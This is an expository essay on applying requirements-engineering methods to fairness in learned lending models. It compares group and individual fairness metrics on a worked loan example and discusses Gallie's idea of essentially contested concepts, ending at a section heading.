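# Specifying fairness for learned models with the methods of requirements engineering

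## Quality requirements for software and measures of fairness for learned models

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering in which people work out what a system must do and what qualities it must have, write this down so that others can check it, and settle conflicts between stakeholders. Over about four decades, its practitioners have developed methods for specifying qualities that are hard to define, such as security and usability. Fairness is a newer candidate for these methods. Banks, courts and employers use learned models, which are programs whose decision rules are fitted to example data rather than written by hand, to help decide who gets a loan, who stays in jail before trial and who gets a job. People disagree about what makes such a model fair, even when they are looking at the same figures.

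### Requirements and the people behind them

The field's standard glossary, Glinz's *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (2025), defines "requirement" in three senses: a need that a stakeholder perceives, a capability or property that a system shall have, and the written record of either. Taken together, these senses describe a condition that a system must meet for its stakeholders to accept it.

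A stakeholder is anyone who influences a system's requirements or is affected by the system. Glinz distinguishes the client, who orders a system, from the customer, who receives it, and the user, who works with it. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's model is none of these but is still a stakeholder. When fairness is at issue, the people with the most to lose are usually outside the project, which can finish without anyone having spoken to them.

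Elicitation means finding out what stakeholders need, including what they cannot readily say. Engineers talk to people, read documents, study existing systems and watch how the work gets done. Glinz adds that elicitation may also mean reconstructing or even creating requirements. The result is a specification, an organised collection of requirements. Each requirement should be unambiguous (people cannot understand it in different ways), verifiable (someone can check whether the finished system meets it) and adequate, which for Glinz means that it expresses what the stakeholders truly want and have agreed on.

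Requirements engineering distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches what people need. Suppose a bank specifies that its model must approve equal shares of men and women, and an audit finds that it approves 70% of each. The model passes verification. But if the original complaint was that women with good repayment prospects were losing out to men with poor ones, the bank specified the wrong requirement, and the specification fails validation.

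Glinz also defines "requirements conflict" in two ways, as requirements that no system can satisfy together and as disagreement among stakeholders about what to require. The remedy for both is negotiation, in which stakeholders work toward an agreement. Fairness produces both kinds of conflict, as the loan figures below begin to show.

### What makes a requirement non-functional

A functional requirement specifies something the system does, for example that it shall compute the monthly repayment on a loan. A non-functional requirement specifies how well the system does it, or within what limits, with security and usability as the standard examples. Nearly every textbook draws this distinction, yet Glinz (2007), in *On Non-Functional Requirements*, found no agreement on what "non-functional" means. He compared thirteen entries from textbooks, standards, a doctoral thesis and Wikipedia. Two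 of them, both IEEE standards, did not define the term. The others disagreed on whether constraints count as non-functional requirements, and on whether such requirements always apply to the whole system or can be local. The thesis defined non-functional requirements as "behavioral properties", which is roughly how the other sources define functional ones.

Glinz's more serious objection is that whether a requirement counts as functional or non-functional depends on its wording. His example is a requirement that the system shall prevent any unauthorised access to customer data, which is non-functional by every definition he lists. It remains non-functional if an engineer writes instead that the probability of unauthorised access shall be below one in 100,000. But it becomes functional if the engineer writes that the database shall admit only users with a valid name and password, although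 the underlying concern is the same.

His own proposal is to sort requirements by the concern behind them and ignore the wording. He offers a series of questions, to put in a fixed order. Did someone state this requirement because of a need to specify:

1. some of the system's behaviour, data or reaction to input? Then it is functional.
2. limits on timing, speed, data volume or throughput? Then it is a performance requirement.
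3. a specific quality that the system shall have? Then it is a specific quality requirement.
4. any other restriction on what the system does or how? Then it is a constraint.

Glinz uses the term "attribute" for both performance requirements and specific quality requirements. He defines a non-functional requirement as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system."

Glinz does not discuss fairness, but his questions can be used to classify it fairly well. A rule that two applications identical except for the applicant's sex must get the same answer comes close to a yes on question 1, since it describes how the system reacts to input. But the classification depends on why someone stated the rule, and the reason is a quality of the decisions rather than a function the bank wants, so fairness normally falls under question 3. Glinz takes his examples of such qualities from an international standard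 that lists reliability, usability, portability and others but not fairness, though his phrase "of the kind" leaves room for it. A requirement that exists only because a statute forbids something falls under question 4, since Glinz expressly names legal and cultural constraints. A single lending project could easily have both kinds of fairness requirement, and both are non-functional. Glinz's 2025 glossary has entries for security, safety, usability and reliability but none for fairness.

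Glinz holds in the 2007 paper that only performance has agreed measures (time, volume, and volume per unit of time), so eliciting a specific quality always includes getting the stakeholders to agree on how to measure it. On this view, the lack of an agreed measure for fairness is no reason to keep it out of requirements engineering, because quality requirements normally lack one, at least at the start.

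The wording still matters for a different purpose, because it settles how anyone can check the requirement. Glinz (2005), in *Rethinking the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements*, distinguishes four forms. Applied to lending, they look like this:

| Wording | Form | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model shall treat applicants fairly." | Qualitative | Not directly. Stakeholders judge a prototype or the running system, or engineers break the goal into smaller goals and measures |
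| "Approval rates for men and women shall differ by at most five percentage points." | Quantitative | Measurement |
| "The system shall send every rejection to a loan officer for review." | Operational | Review, test or formal proof |
| "The model shall not take sex as an input." | Declarative | Review |

All four could come from the same concern about fairness, and a model could meet any one of them while breaking the others. Moving from the first row to the second means choosing one of many measures of fairness.

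### A loan model and two groups of applicants

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) count more than 20 popular fairness metrics in *EARN Fairness*. A fairness criterion is a stated condition under which a model's decisions count as fair, and a fairness metric is the number used to test whether the model meets it. Most of these metrics compare groups that differ in a protected characteristic, an attribute such as sex or ethnicity on the basis of which the law or the setting forbids treating people differently.

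Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,000 in group B, and a learned model approves or rejects each one. Suppose also that we know who would repay, although in practice a bank can't know this about the people it rejects.

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Group A, rejected | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Group A, all** | **800** | **200** | **1,000** |
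| Group B, approved | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Group B, rejected | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| **Group B, all** | **600** | **400** | **1,000** |

Each half of this table is a confusion matrix. If approval counts as the "positive" decision, then in group A the 720 are true positives, the 80 approved applicants who would not repay are false positives, the 80 rejected applicants who would repay are false negatives, and the 120 are true negatives. The base rate, the share of a group that would repay, is 80% in group A and 60% in group B.

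Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate. If *d* = 1 means approval and *G* is the group, the condition is P(*d* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*d* = 1 | *G* = B). A model that approves 800 of 1,000 people in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B fails this condition because its approval rates are 80% and 60%.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this criterion. First, a bank could satisfy it by approving creditworthy people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages matched. This could happen without ill will if the bank had little data on one of the groups. Second, the criterion rules out a perfect model. A program that predicted repayment without error would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, and so would not meet the criterion. The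 second objection is less persuasive to someone who thinks past unfairness caused the difference in base rates.

Hardt and his co-authors instead proposed equal opportunity, which requires that, among people who merit the favourable decision, each group receives it at the same rate. They describe it in terms of lending, where people who pay back their loans should have had an equal chance of getting one. With *Y* = 1 for an applicant who would repay, P(*d* = 1 | *Y* = 1) must be the same in both groups. In the example, the rates are 720 of 800 and 540 of 600, both 90%, so the criterion holds, as it would for a perfect model.

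Predictive parity conditions on the decision rather than the outcome. Among people given the favourable decision, the same share in each group must turn out to merit it, so the quantity to compare is P(*Y* = 1 | *d* = 1). Of the 800 approved applicants in group A, 720 would repay; of the 600 in group B, 540 would. Both shares are 90%, which matches the figures for equal opportunity only because this model approves exactly as many people in each group as would repay. When predictive parity holds, an approval carries the same risk for the bank whichever group the borrower belongs to.

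Predictive equality holds when the false positive rate, P(*d* = 1 | *Y* = 0), is the same in both groups. This rate is the share of people who receive the favourable decision among those who do not merit it. The model approves 80 of the 200 people in group A who would not repay (40%) and 60 of the 400 in group B (15%), so it does not satisfy the criterion.

So the same 2,000 decisions are fair by equal opportunity and predictive parity, but unfair by demographic parity and predictive equality. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that several such criteria cannot all hold when base rates differ, so better engineering would not remove the disagreement.

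Predictive equality compares false positive rates between groups, so it can measure a different harm when applied in a new setting. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines it for bail decisions, where the "positive" decision is to detain. A false positive there is a defendant who is jailed but would not have committed a violent crime. In lending, a false positive is a person who gets a loan and defaults on it. The lending counterpart of the wrongly jailed defendant is a false negative, an applicant who is refused a loan but would have repaid it. In the example, the model rejects 10% of the applicants who would have repaid in each group.

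The bail case also produced the best-known public dispute over metrics, which *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) recounts. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending, had unequal error rates between groups. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the system was fair because it satisfied predictive parity and equal accuracy, and both sides could be right about the figures.

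### Further group criteria, and a test on real data

Several other criteria use the same table. Equalized odds, also from Hardt and his co-authors, requires both equal opportunity and predictive equality. Conditional use accuracy equality requires predictive parity and also that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would not have repaid. Overall accuracy equality compares the groups' shares of correct decisions, counting both approvals and rejections, and treatment equality compares their ratios of false negatives to false positives.

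Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates across groups only among applicants who are alike in a set of "legitimate" factors, such as credit history and employment. Someone has to decide which factors are legitimate. Calibration applies to models that give each applicant a score. It requires that, among applicants with the same score, the same share of each group repays.

A specification that gives a fairness criterion only by name is ambiguous in the sense that requirements engineers warn against, because writers use the names inconsistently. Demographic parity is also called statistical parity and group fairness. Luo and colleagues call predictive parity the "outcome test", and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that some writers use "predictive parity" to mean calibration.

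*Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) tests most of these criteria on real records from the German Credit Dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants and whether each had a good or bad credit score. Verma and Rubin trained a standard statistical classifier (logistic regression) on the data. They compared its results for married and divorced men with those for married and divorced women, because the data included no single women. In this test, a predicted "good" score stands in for an approval.

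| Criterion | Loan example: group A, group B | German data: men, women (Verma and Rubin) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80%, 60%: fails | 81%, 75%: fails |
| Equal opportunity | 90%, 90%: holds | 86%, 86%: holds |
| Predictive equality | 40%, 15%: fails | 70%, 55%: fails |
| Equalized odds | fails | fails |
| Predictive parity | 90%, 90%: holds | 73%, 74%: holds |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | 90%, 90% and 60%, 85%: fails | 73%, 74% and 49%, 63%: fails |
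| Overall accuracy equality | 84%, 88%: not equal | 68%, 71%: holds |
| Treatment equality | 1.0, 1.0: holds | 0.56, 0.62: fails |

The real data give the same verdicts as the invented figures on the first six rows. For overall accuracy, Verma and Rubin judged a gap of three percentage points minor and let the criterion pass, as they did for conditional statistical parity at 46% against 49%. They counted the six-point gap in demographic parity as a failure. These judgments are reasonable, but they aren't based on a stated threshold, and a stricter or more lenient reader could reverse several verdicts. The comparison also uses only one small dataset and one classifier.

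A model can satisfy a group criterion and still be unfair within the group. In *Software Fairness*, Brun and Meliou (2018) imagine a system that recommends loans for all the tall applicants and none of the short ones in one race, and does the reverse in another. Demographic parity by race can still hold because the totals can be equal. Subgroup fairness tries to address this by applying group metrics to combinations of characteristics, such as black women. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and some contain few people or none.

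### Fairness toward individuals

Individual fairness compares people rather than rates. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) stated that a model should treat similar individuals similarly, using a measure of similarity designed for the task. Luo and colleagues list this as consistency. The difference between the model's treatment of applicants *x* and *y* may not exceed the distance *k*(*x*, *y*) between them. Defining *k* is the difficult part, because it requires deciding, for example, whether two applicants with the same income and different postcodes are alike for the purpose of a loan.

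Verma and Rubin show that the result of a fairness test depends on how similarity between applicants is defined. They first counted two applicants as similar only if they matched in everything except sex. They made a copy of each applicant with the opposite sex and ran both through the classifier. The predicted score changed between good and bad for 8.8% of applicants. They then tried a distance based on age. No applicants violated the fairness rule when their copies differed from them by five years, but 6.7% did when the difference was 25 years.

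They also retrained the classifier without any information on sex, a policy that researchers call fairness through unawareness, and the difference between the copies vanished. A model with no input for sex must give the same answer when only the sex changes, whatever it has learned from the remaining attributes. The result therefore does not show that no other attribute was standing in for sex, although they took it as a sign of this. Hardt and his co-authors consider unawareness ineffective because other attributes often allow a model to predict the missing one.

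*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair toward a person if it would be the same had that person belonged to a different group. Testing this can require changing more than the group entry on a form, because other entries may also depend on group membership. If women in some country have shorter employment records because of how employers treat them, a woman would have a longer record had she been a man, and the comparison has to use that longer record. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the criterion depends on a causal model.

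### The claim that fairness is a requirement like security

By 2018 machine learning researchers had produced most of these criteria. Brun and Meliou, two computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, noticed that software engineers had taken little part. At that year's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency they found plenty of machine learning, policy and legal experts and few people from their own field. Their paper is a call to action addressed to that field. As with security and quality, they argue, it is not enough to deal with fairness once the system exists: "fairness needs to be a first-class entity in the software engineering process". They set four tasks:

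1. elicit and specify requirements that capture fairness properties;
2. design the system's architecture with those requirements in view;
3. validate and verify the fairness of the finished product;
4. maintain its fairness as the software changes.

They have two main reasons. First, experience with other qualities shows that developers seldom achieve them if they ignore them until the system is complete. Second, biased training data are only one source of unfairness. Ambiguous requirements, poor design, programming errors and unexpected interactions between components can also cause it. Their example is E-Verify, a US government service that employers use to check whether new staff are allowed to work. It rejected naturalised citizens 30 times as often as citizens by birth because of errors in a database, which a fairer learning algorithm would not have fixed.

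For the requirements task, they ask for a catalogue of fairness definitions with guidance on when each one applies, and for tools that detect when requirements contradict each other or have side effects. They had seen such a side effect in earlier work, where forbidding a model to discriminate by gender made it discriminate considerably more by race on one dataset.

Brun and Meliou argue by analogy, and their evidence is uneven. They document many unfair systems but do not compare projects that specified fairness early with projects that did not, so they infer the benefit of early specification from security and quality. They also admit that many definitions of fairness cannot be satisfied simultaneously. They point out that security and usability often conflict too, but those are two separate qualities, whereas the conflicting definitions of fairness are interpretations of the same quality.

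Researchers took up the call unevenly. *Software Fairness Debt*, a 2024 review, found 39 studies of software fairness published between 2017 and 2023. Of these, 22 belonged to software testing, 10 to design and implementation, and 7 to software engineering in general, with no separate group for requirements. More recent work reports much the same gap. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) says fairness is often an afterthought. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) calls the treatment of fairness in requirements engineering fragmented and inconsistent, with practitioners often disagreeing about which notion of fairness applies.

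Ramadan and colleagues give an example of an incomplete fairness requirement: a loan system must treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. The requirement does not define "fairly", and "financial background" might cover income, job history or place of residence, any of which can be a proxy for a protected characteristic. They want a fairness requirement to name the people it protects, the characteristics on which the system should not distinguish between them, the attributes whose use is justified even if it disadvantages one group, and the notion of fairness that applies. Their position paper outlines software to help engineers specify these four items, but they have not yet tested it.

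## What it means for a requirement to be contested

The last item that Ramadan and colleagues want in a fairness requirement is the notion of fairness that applies, which is hard to specify when stakeholders do not share one. Engineers meet disagreement in every project and have methods for handling most of it. Whether those methods work for fairness depends on the kind of disagreement.

### Four kinds of disagreement

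A requirement is vague when its wording doesn't make clear what would satisfy it. Suppose a bank's specification requires "similar" approval rates for men and women. Everyone may know what an approval rate is and why the bank compares the two rates, and still not know whether 81% and 75% are similar. They need a threshold, and any reasonable one will end the discussion.

"The application form shall be easy to fill in" is context-dependent, although it too looks vague. People can settle it once they know who the users are and where they will be working. A number alone won't settle it, because a loan officer who enters forty applications a day wants shortcuts and few explanations, while someone applying for the first time on a phone wants the opposite.

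In a conflict of interests, people agree on what a requirement means but want different outcomes. The bank's risk department may want to lend only to applicants with at least a 90% chance of repaying, while a consumer group may want the threshold to be 70%. They can settle the conflict by bargaining, or one side can get its way.

A requirement is contested when people dispute what it means even after they agree on the facts and the setting. The loan model described earlier approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and 90% of the people in each group who would repay. One stakeholder calls it fair because creditworthy people have the same chance of approval in both groups. Another calls it unfair because banks refused group B credit for decades, which is why its members now repay less often, and the model carries that disadvantage forward. Both want a fair model but disagree about what fairness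 means, so neither more data nor a fuller description of the bank and its customers will settle the dispute.

A dispute can be of several kinds at once. A bank that defends equal opportunity may both believe in it and know that it costs less than equal approval rates. People can also argue about fairness while agreeing on what it means. *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning* (2025) separates disagreement within a shared concept from disagreement between rival concepts, and distinguishes them by how systematic the disagreement is. Two loan officers who both think that fairness means rewarding merit may still argue over one applicant with a gap in her employment record. If they disagree about every applicant whose record reflects past exclusion, they probably have different concepts of fairness.

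### Gallie's conditions

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives the standard analysis of contested concepts. Gallie, a philosopher, wanted to know why people keep arguing about art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life even after it has become plain that each side uses the word for its own purposes. He thought that some of these disputes are genuine, although observers tend to dismiss them as clashes of interest with reasons added afterwards. Respectable arguments and evidence sustain the genuine disputes, but no argument can settle them.

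His model is an invented sport like skittles, in which several teams simply bowl at some objects. Nobody keeps score and there are no judges. One team has perfected speed, another direction, another spin, and each has supporters who call it "the champions" because they think it plays the game best. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Supporters of the other teams may admit this without conceding that it is the best team, and they keep trying to win people over to their own team and their view of good bowling.

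From this example Gallie draws seven conditions:

1. The concept is appraisive, so that to apply it is to credit something with value.
2. The thing it credits has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe its worth in rival ways, by ranking the parts differently, and none of these descriptions is absurd at the outset.
4. It is open, which means that changing circumstances can modify it in ways that nobody can predict.
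5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All parties trace their use back to an exemplar, an original achievement or tradition whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that their continuing competition sustains or develops that achievement as well as possible.

Gallie's first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. He added the exemplar and the benefit of competition to answer the objection that the teams in his example might be playing different games under one name. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, their argument rests on a confusion, and using a separate word for each aim would end it. The same could be true of fairness metrics. Equal opportunity and demographic parity are different quantities, so engineers could use their separate names and stop arguing, unless both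 sides think they are answering the same question.

The table compares fairness with three other qualities that engineers write requirements for. The judgments about security and usability are based on how engineers usually use those words.

| Condition | Fairness | Privacy | Security | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisive | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Several parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
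| Rival rankings of the parts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only until users and task are known |
| Open to change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parties defend rival meanings | Yes | Disputed | Seldom | Seldom |
| Common exemplar | Weak | Plausible | None obvious | None obvious |
| Competition improves it | Possible | Possible | Little rivalry to judge by | Little rivalry to judge by |

Fairness meets the first five conditions fairly easily. Van Nood and Yeomans (2021), in *Fairness as Equal Concession*, identify its several parts by listing objections that people make to decisions: that a group with a history of disadvantage should get more than an equal share, that the rule was arbitrary even though the result was acceptable, that the decision-maker did not see the facts justly, or that the institution perpetuates injustice and should not be deciding at all. A rejected loan applicant could raise any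 of these objections.

Gallie's nearest example to fairness is social justice, for which he found only two rival descriptions. In the first, justice means that people of merit receive what they are due. In the second, it means that people cooperate to produce the necessities of a worthwhile life and distribute them so that everyone who cooperates has such a life. He calls these liberal and socialist but thinks any decent morality contains both, as when parents encourage a child sometimes to show her worth and sometimes to help the family. In lending, someone who puts merit first will look at the applicants who would repay, while someone who puts distribution first will look at who gets credit. The comparison is loose, since not every loan buys a necessity, but it helps explain why equal opportunity and demographic parity both sound like fairness.

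The exemplar is the weak point, and an obvious candidate for it is the old precept "treat like cases alike". *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart divided justice into this constant precept and a varying criterion for deciding which cases are alike. Nearly all the disagreement is about the criterion. Van Nood and Yeomans find the precept almost empty. They point to Aristotle, who would distribute honours and wealth in proportion to character, restore injured parties to their original standing, and exchange goods at equal value. Both "like" and "treat" mean something different in each case, and someone who already has the right criteria learns nothing from the precept.

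A tradition may be a better exemplar of fairness than a formula. Gallie accepted a tradition as the exemplar of democracy, namely a long and untidy history of revolts and reforms against inequality. Campaigns against discrimination in lending and employment could be the exemplar for fairness.

Whether privacy is contested has been debated more fully. Mulligan, Koopman and Doty argued in 2016 that it is essentially contested, so people should expect disputes about it and use them. They pointed to the concept's openness: nineteenth-century lawyers understood privacy as being let alone, and in the twentieth century it came to include control over personal data. O'Hara (2018), in *Privacy*, objects that this added a new kind of privacy without transforming the concept, because being let alone still counts. O'Hara also doubts that privacy is appraisive in the way Gallie requires, since prisoners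 in solitary confinement have plenty of privacy and no reason to value it. On this view, people mostly agree about whether they have privacy and argue about whether they want it. Disputes about duty or justice are instead about what the concept means, because people already agree that they want it.

O'Hara supports this with a hypothetical country that publishes everyone's tax returns, except those of a few well-connected people who manage to keep theirs secret. That is wrong, but publishing theirs as well or no longer publishing anyone's would be equally good remedies. By contrast, if a country treats some people justly and others unjustly, nobody would suggest treating everyone unjustly.

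Fairness passes this test as a value, but demographic parity does not. A bank that approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B can satisfy demographic parity by approving more people in group B, or by cutting group A's approval rate to 60%, which means turning down 200 more of every 1,000 applicants in that group. Few people would be equally content with both. This is one reason to doubt that any such metric captures everything people mean by fairness.

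Scholars still disagree about what privacy is. Solove (2026) rejects essentialist accounts and defends a pluralistic concept of privacy based on family resemblances. *A critique of current approaches to privacy in machine learning* (2025) finds that privacy is contested both between and within disciplines. Usability, by contrast, is mainly context-dependent, and specialists made it measurable by first specifying the users, the task and the setting. People argue much less about what security is than about how much of it to pay for.

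### How four fields use the word

Some of the trouble over fairness arises because people in different professions use the word differently. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) examined the literature of their own fields, including law, statistics and computer science, and the philosophy those fields cite. Their account is an informed description of the disagreement, but they did not aim for a complete review or count how often each meaning occurs.

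American law addresses fairness through rules on discrimination and procedure. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, for example by refusing credit because of someone's marital status. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule, such as scoring applicants by postcode, harms a protected group more than others and either serves no business need or serves one that a less harmful rule could meet. Due process, which binds governments, concerns whether people can see the evidence used in a decision about them, and challenge or correct it.

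Philosophers connect fairness with what is morally right, but disagree about what makes something right. Utilitarians add up the good and bad consequences of an action. John Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose without knowing their own place in it, and accepted inequalities only if they leave the least advantaged better off. Luck egalitarians want people's prospects to depend on responsible choices rather than chance. Elizabeth Anderson replied that the proper aim is to end oppression.

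Social scientists study fairness in institutions, markets and relations of power. Many hold that race is a social construct, and so object to treating it as a variable that an engineer can remove from a dataset.

Computer scientists and mathematicians define fairness for a particular task. When two people share a cake, one can cut and the other choose, so that neither prefers the other's slice. For learned models, they compare groups or individuals using criteria like those in the loan example. Mulligan and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat these criteria as specifications of fairness, and prefer to call them "operationalizations of criteria it may be unreasonable to violate". Failing a test of equal opportunity would then be a reason to look for unfairness, but a model that passed could still be unfair.

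Mulligan and colleagues use the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS to show what happens when people leave these differences unstated. Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, yet a given score meant the same risk regardless of race. They conclude that the two sides disagreed only about what fairness requires in criminal justice, not about how the tool performed.

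Both sides also focused on the scores and paid little attention to how courts used them. In interviews with the sociologist Angèle Christin, a senior judge reported ignoring the scores, and Christin found that probation officers changed the inputs until the tool gave the score they thought right. A fair score might have little effect in such a court. Mulligan and colleagues believe that vagueness about all this limited what people could learn from the dispute, which counts against Gallie's hope that competition improves a concept. But the dispute did lead researchers to prove that the two demands conflict.

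Mulligan and colleagues offer an "analytic", a set of questions under six headings, to reveal such differences. The right-hand column applies these questions to lending.

| Heading | What it asks | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | What is fairness for, and what justifies it? What is its opposite? What is a clear example? | Should the bank reward people who will repay, or help to make up for past exclusion from credit? |
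| Relationship to society | How does fairness relate to justice? Whose viewpoint counts? Where does the system end? | Is the system only the model, or also the loan officer and the bank's rules? |
| Unfairness | What violates fairness, who does it, and what harm follows? | Is it unfair in itself to judge an applicant by statistics about other people? |
| Protection | What should fairness provide, and to whom? | Does it protect individuals or groups, and which groups? |
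| Provision | Who has to be fair, by what means, and who puts it into practice? | Is this a job for the developers, the bank's managers or the law? |
| Context | Where and how widely does fairness apply, and when does anyone measure it? | Does the bank check at approval, or years later when loans have gone bad? |

An engineer could use this analytic as a checklist for elicitation. Its questions do not favour any answer, and Mulligan and colleagues want to expose differences rather than smooth them over. They tried it on COMPAS, when the positions were already known, and one of them hoped to use it in designing 16 pilot projects for pretrial risk assessment in California. The paper therefore gives no evidence on whether the analytic helps a project team reach a decision.

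### The argument from contestedness

If fairness is contested, there is a simple argument against specifying it with the methods of requirements engineering:

1. These methods presuppose that stakeholders can agree on what a quality is.
2. Stakeholders cannot agree on what fairness is.
3. Therefore the methods do not transfer to fairness.

Engineers can write requirements with less agreement among stakeholders than the field's vocabulary suggests. Glinz makes stakeholders' agreement part of what an adequate specification is, which gives some support to the claim that the methods presuppose agreement. But in security, engineers have to ask whom a system should protect and against whom, and stakeholders answer differently. A bank may consider its app secure when strangers cannot get into it. A customer whose violent former partner knows the answers to all her security questions is worried about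 a different attacker, and a customer who distrusts the bank's staff is worried about another. Engineers still write security requirements, by naming what they want to protect and from whom.

Fairness requirements are only partly comparable to security requirements. Once engineers have named the attackers, most of the disagreement about a security requirement is settled, and they can often defend against several attackers at once. But a fairness requirement can name the groups and the decision and still leave open whether the model should satisfy equal opportunity or demographic parity.

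People can agree on a fairness criterion without agreeing on a theory of fairness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. People who differ over first principles accept the same result in a particular case, each for their own reasons. Suppose a bank proposes that the approval rates of creditworthy men and women shall differ by no more than three percentage points. The sales director accepts this because every good customer turned away is lost income. A compliance officer accepts it because it will be easy to defend to a regulator, and a women's organisation accepts it because it is better than what the bank did before. Their agreement is enough for a contract, even though nobody has defined fairness.

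AI ethics codes agree on fairness only in general terms. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* cites a review of AI policy documents in which justice and fairness varied least across regions and cultures. It adds that people who share an abstract understanding of fairness may still disagree about how to put it into practice. Engineers need agreement on the concrete criterion, but not on the abstract idea.

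Such an agreement may not last, however. Gallie remarks that the proper use of a contested concept in one situation does not reliably show how to use it in the next. If the bank starts lending to small businesses, the sales director and the women's organisation will have no shared principle for extending their criterion and will have to negotiate again. Van Nood and Yeomans expect people to keep revising their judgments of fairness. They adopt the philosopher Christopher McMahon's idea that an arrangement is fair when each participant believes that all have conceded about equally. This idea suits negotiation well, but it is itself a theory of fairness, and someone who thinks that group B has already conceded enough could reject it.

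The claim that stakeholders cannot agree on what fairness is may also be too strong. Part of the disagreement is only about words, and a glossary would resolve it. For example, if the bank rejects an applicant because of an error in her file, she can complain without comparing herself to anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers complaints of this kind along with comparative ones, and treats the choice between calling them matters of fairness or of justice as unimportant.

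Reuben Binns argued in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020) that these two families of criteria also conflict less deeply than they seem to. Both can express the same egalitarian concerns, and they conflict mainly when people apply them without asking what causes the unfairness in a particular setting. In the earlier example, women have shorter employment records because of how employers treat them. A bank that compares applicants individually can count a woman with a shorter record as similar to a man with a longer one, which brings the two groups' approval rates closer together. But stakeholders still have to agree that employers caused the difference and that a bank should correct for it, so Binns's argument makes the dispute more productive without ending it. It also does not resolve conflicts between group criteria.

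Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, goes further and denies that most of the statistical criteria are conditions of fairness. In his example, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, people each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads. Using only the coin, an algorithm predicts that someone is a "heads person" if that chance is above 50%. This seems unfair to no one, yet it can violate most of the criteria.

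Some invented figures show how. Put 100 people in each of two rooms. In room A, 50 people have coins with a 90% chance of heads and 50 have coins with a 10% chance. In room B the chances are 60% and 40%. The algorithm predicts heads for 50 people in each room, and the expected results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads people (base rate) | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Heads people with a heads prediction (equal opportunity) | 45 of 50, 90% | 30 of 50, 60% |
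| Heads predictions that come true (predictive parity) | 45 of 50, 90% | 30 of 50, 60% |
| Tails people with a heads prediction (predictive equality) | 5 of 50, 10% | 20 of 50, 40% |

Three criteria fail because the coins in room B are harder to predict, even though the base rates are equal and the algorithm never considers which room a person is in. Demographic parity holds here, but it would fail if room B had more coins with a low chance. If an obviously fair procedure can violate a criterion, satisfying that criterion is not necessary for fairness.

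A reply titled *People Are Not Coins* objects that predictions about people usually rest on data about other, similar people. The algorithm in Hedden's example is given each coin's true chance, but a bank only estimates an applicant's chance from the records of past borrowers. If the bank's model makes more errors in group B, those applicants may be harder to predict, like the coins in room B, or the bank may have collected poor data about them, which it could fix. Unequal error rates are therefore worth investigating even if Hedden is correct. His argument also gives stakeholders no positive account of fairness to agree on. The example leaves out how people got their coins, so it doesn't address the concerns of someone who objects to the loan model because of past exclusion from credit.

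In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) rejects the question of whether an algorithm can be fair. He argues that the statistical properties of algorithms reveal little about what happens to people, so we should examine the organisations that use them. An engineer would then write requirements for the whole lending process, including appeals and the conduct of loan officers, not only for the model. The stakeholders could still disagree about which outcomes of that process are fair.

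The argument from contestedness is therefore only partly right. The methods can remove vagueness, establish the context and help people with different interests bargain. They can also lead people to accept the same criterion for different reasons. An auditor can then verify the model against that criterion, whatever the auditor thinks fairness is. Validation is harder, because it means establishing whether the criterion is what the stakeholders needed. If the specification requires equal opportunity, a stakeholder who cares about merit will say that the loan model is what was needed, and one who cares about past exclusion will say that it is not. Further elicitation would not resolve this disagreement, because neither stakeholder has misread anything.

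A specification should therefore record whose notion of fairness it adopts, and who objected and why. The rejected notions are worth keeping on file because, as Gallie argues, rival uses of a contested concept have "permanent potential critical value" for one's own. He also considers the objection that people who lose hope of converting their opponents might decide to get rid of them. He answers that this gives too much credit to people who will reason only if they can expect to win. In a bank, the more likely danger is that a manager hears that fairness is contested and picks the metric that costs the bank least. Karklina (2022), writing about human dignity, warns that calling a concept essentially contested is tempting because it removes the pressure to define it. The bank still faces that pressure, because before it releases the model someone has to decide whether approving 80% of one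 group and 60% of the other is acceptable.

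## Recording fairness as a goal without a clear-cut test

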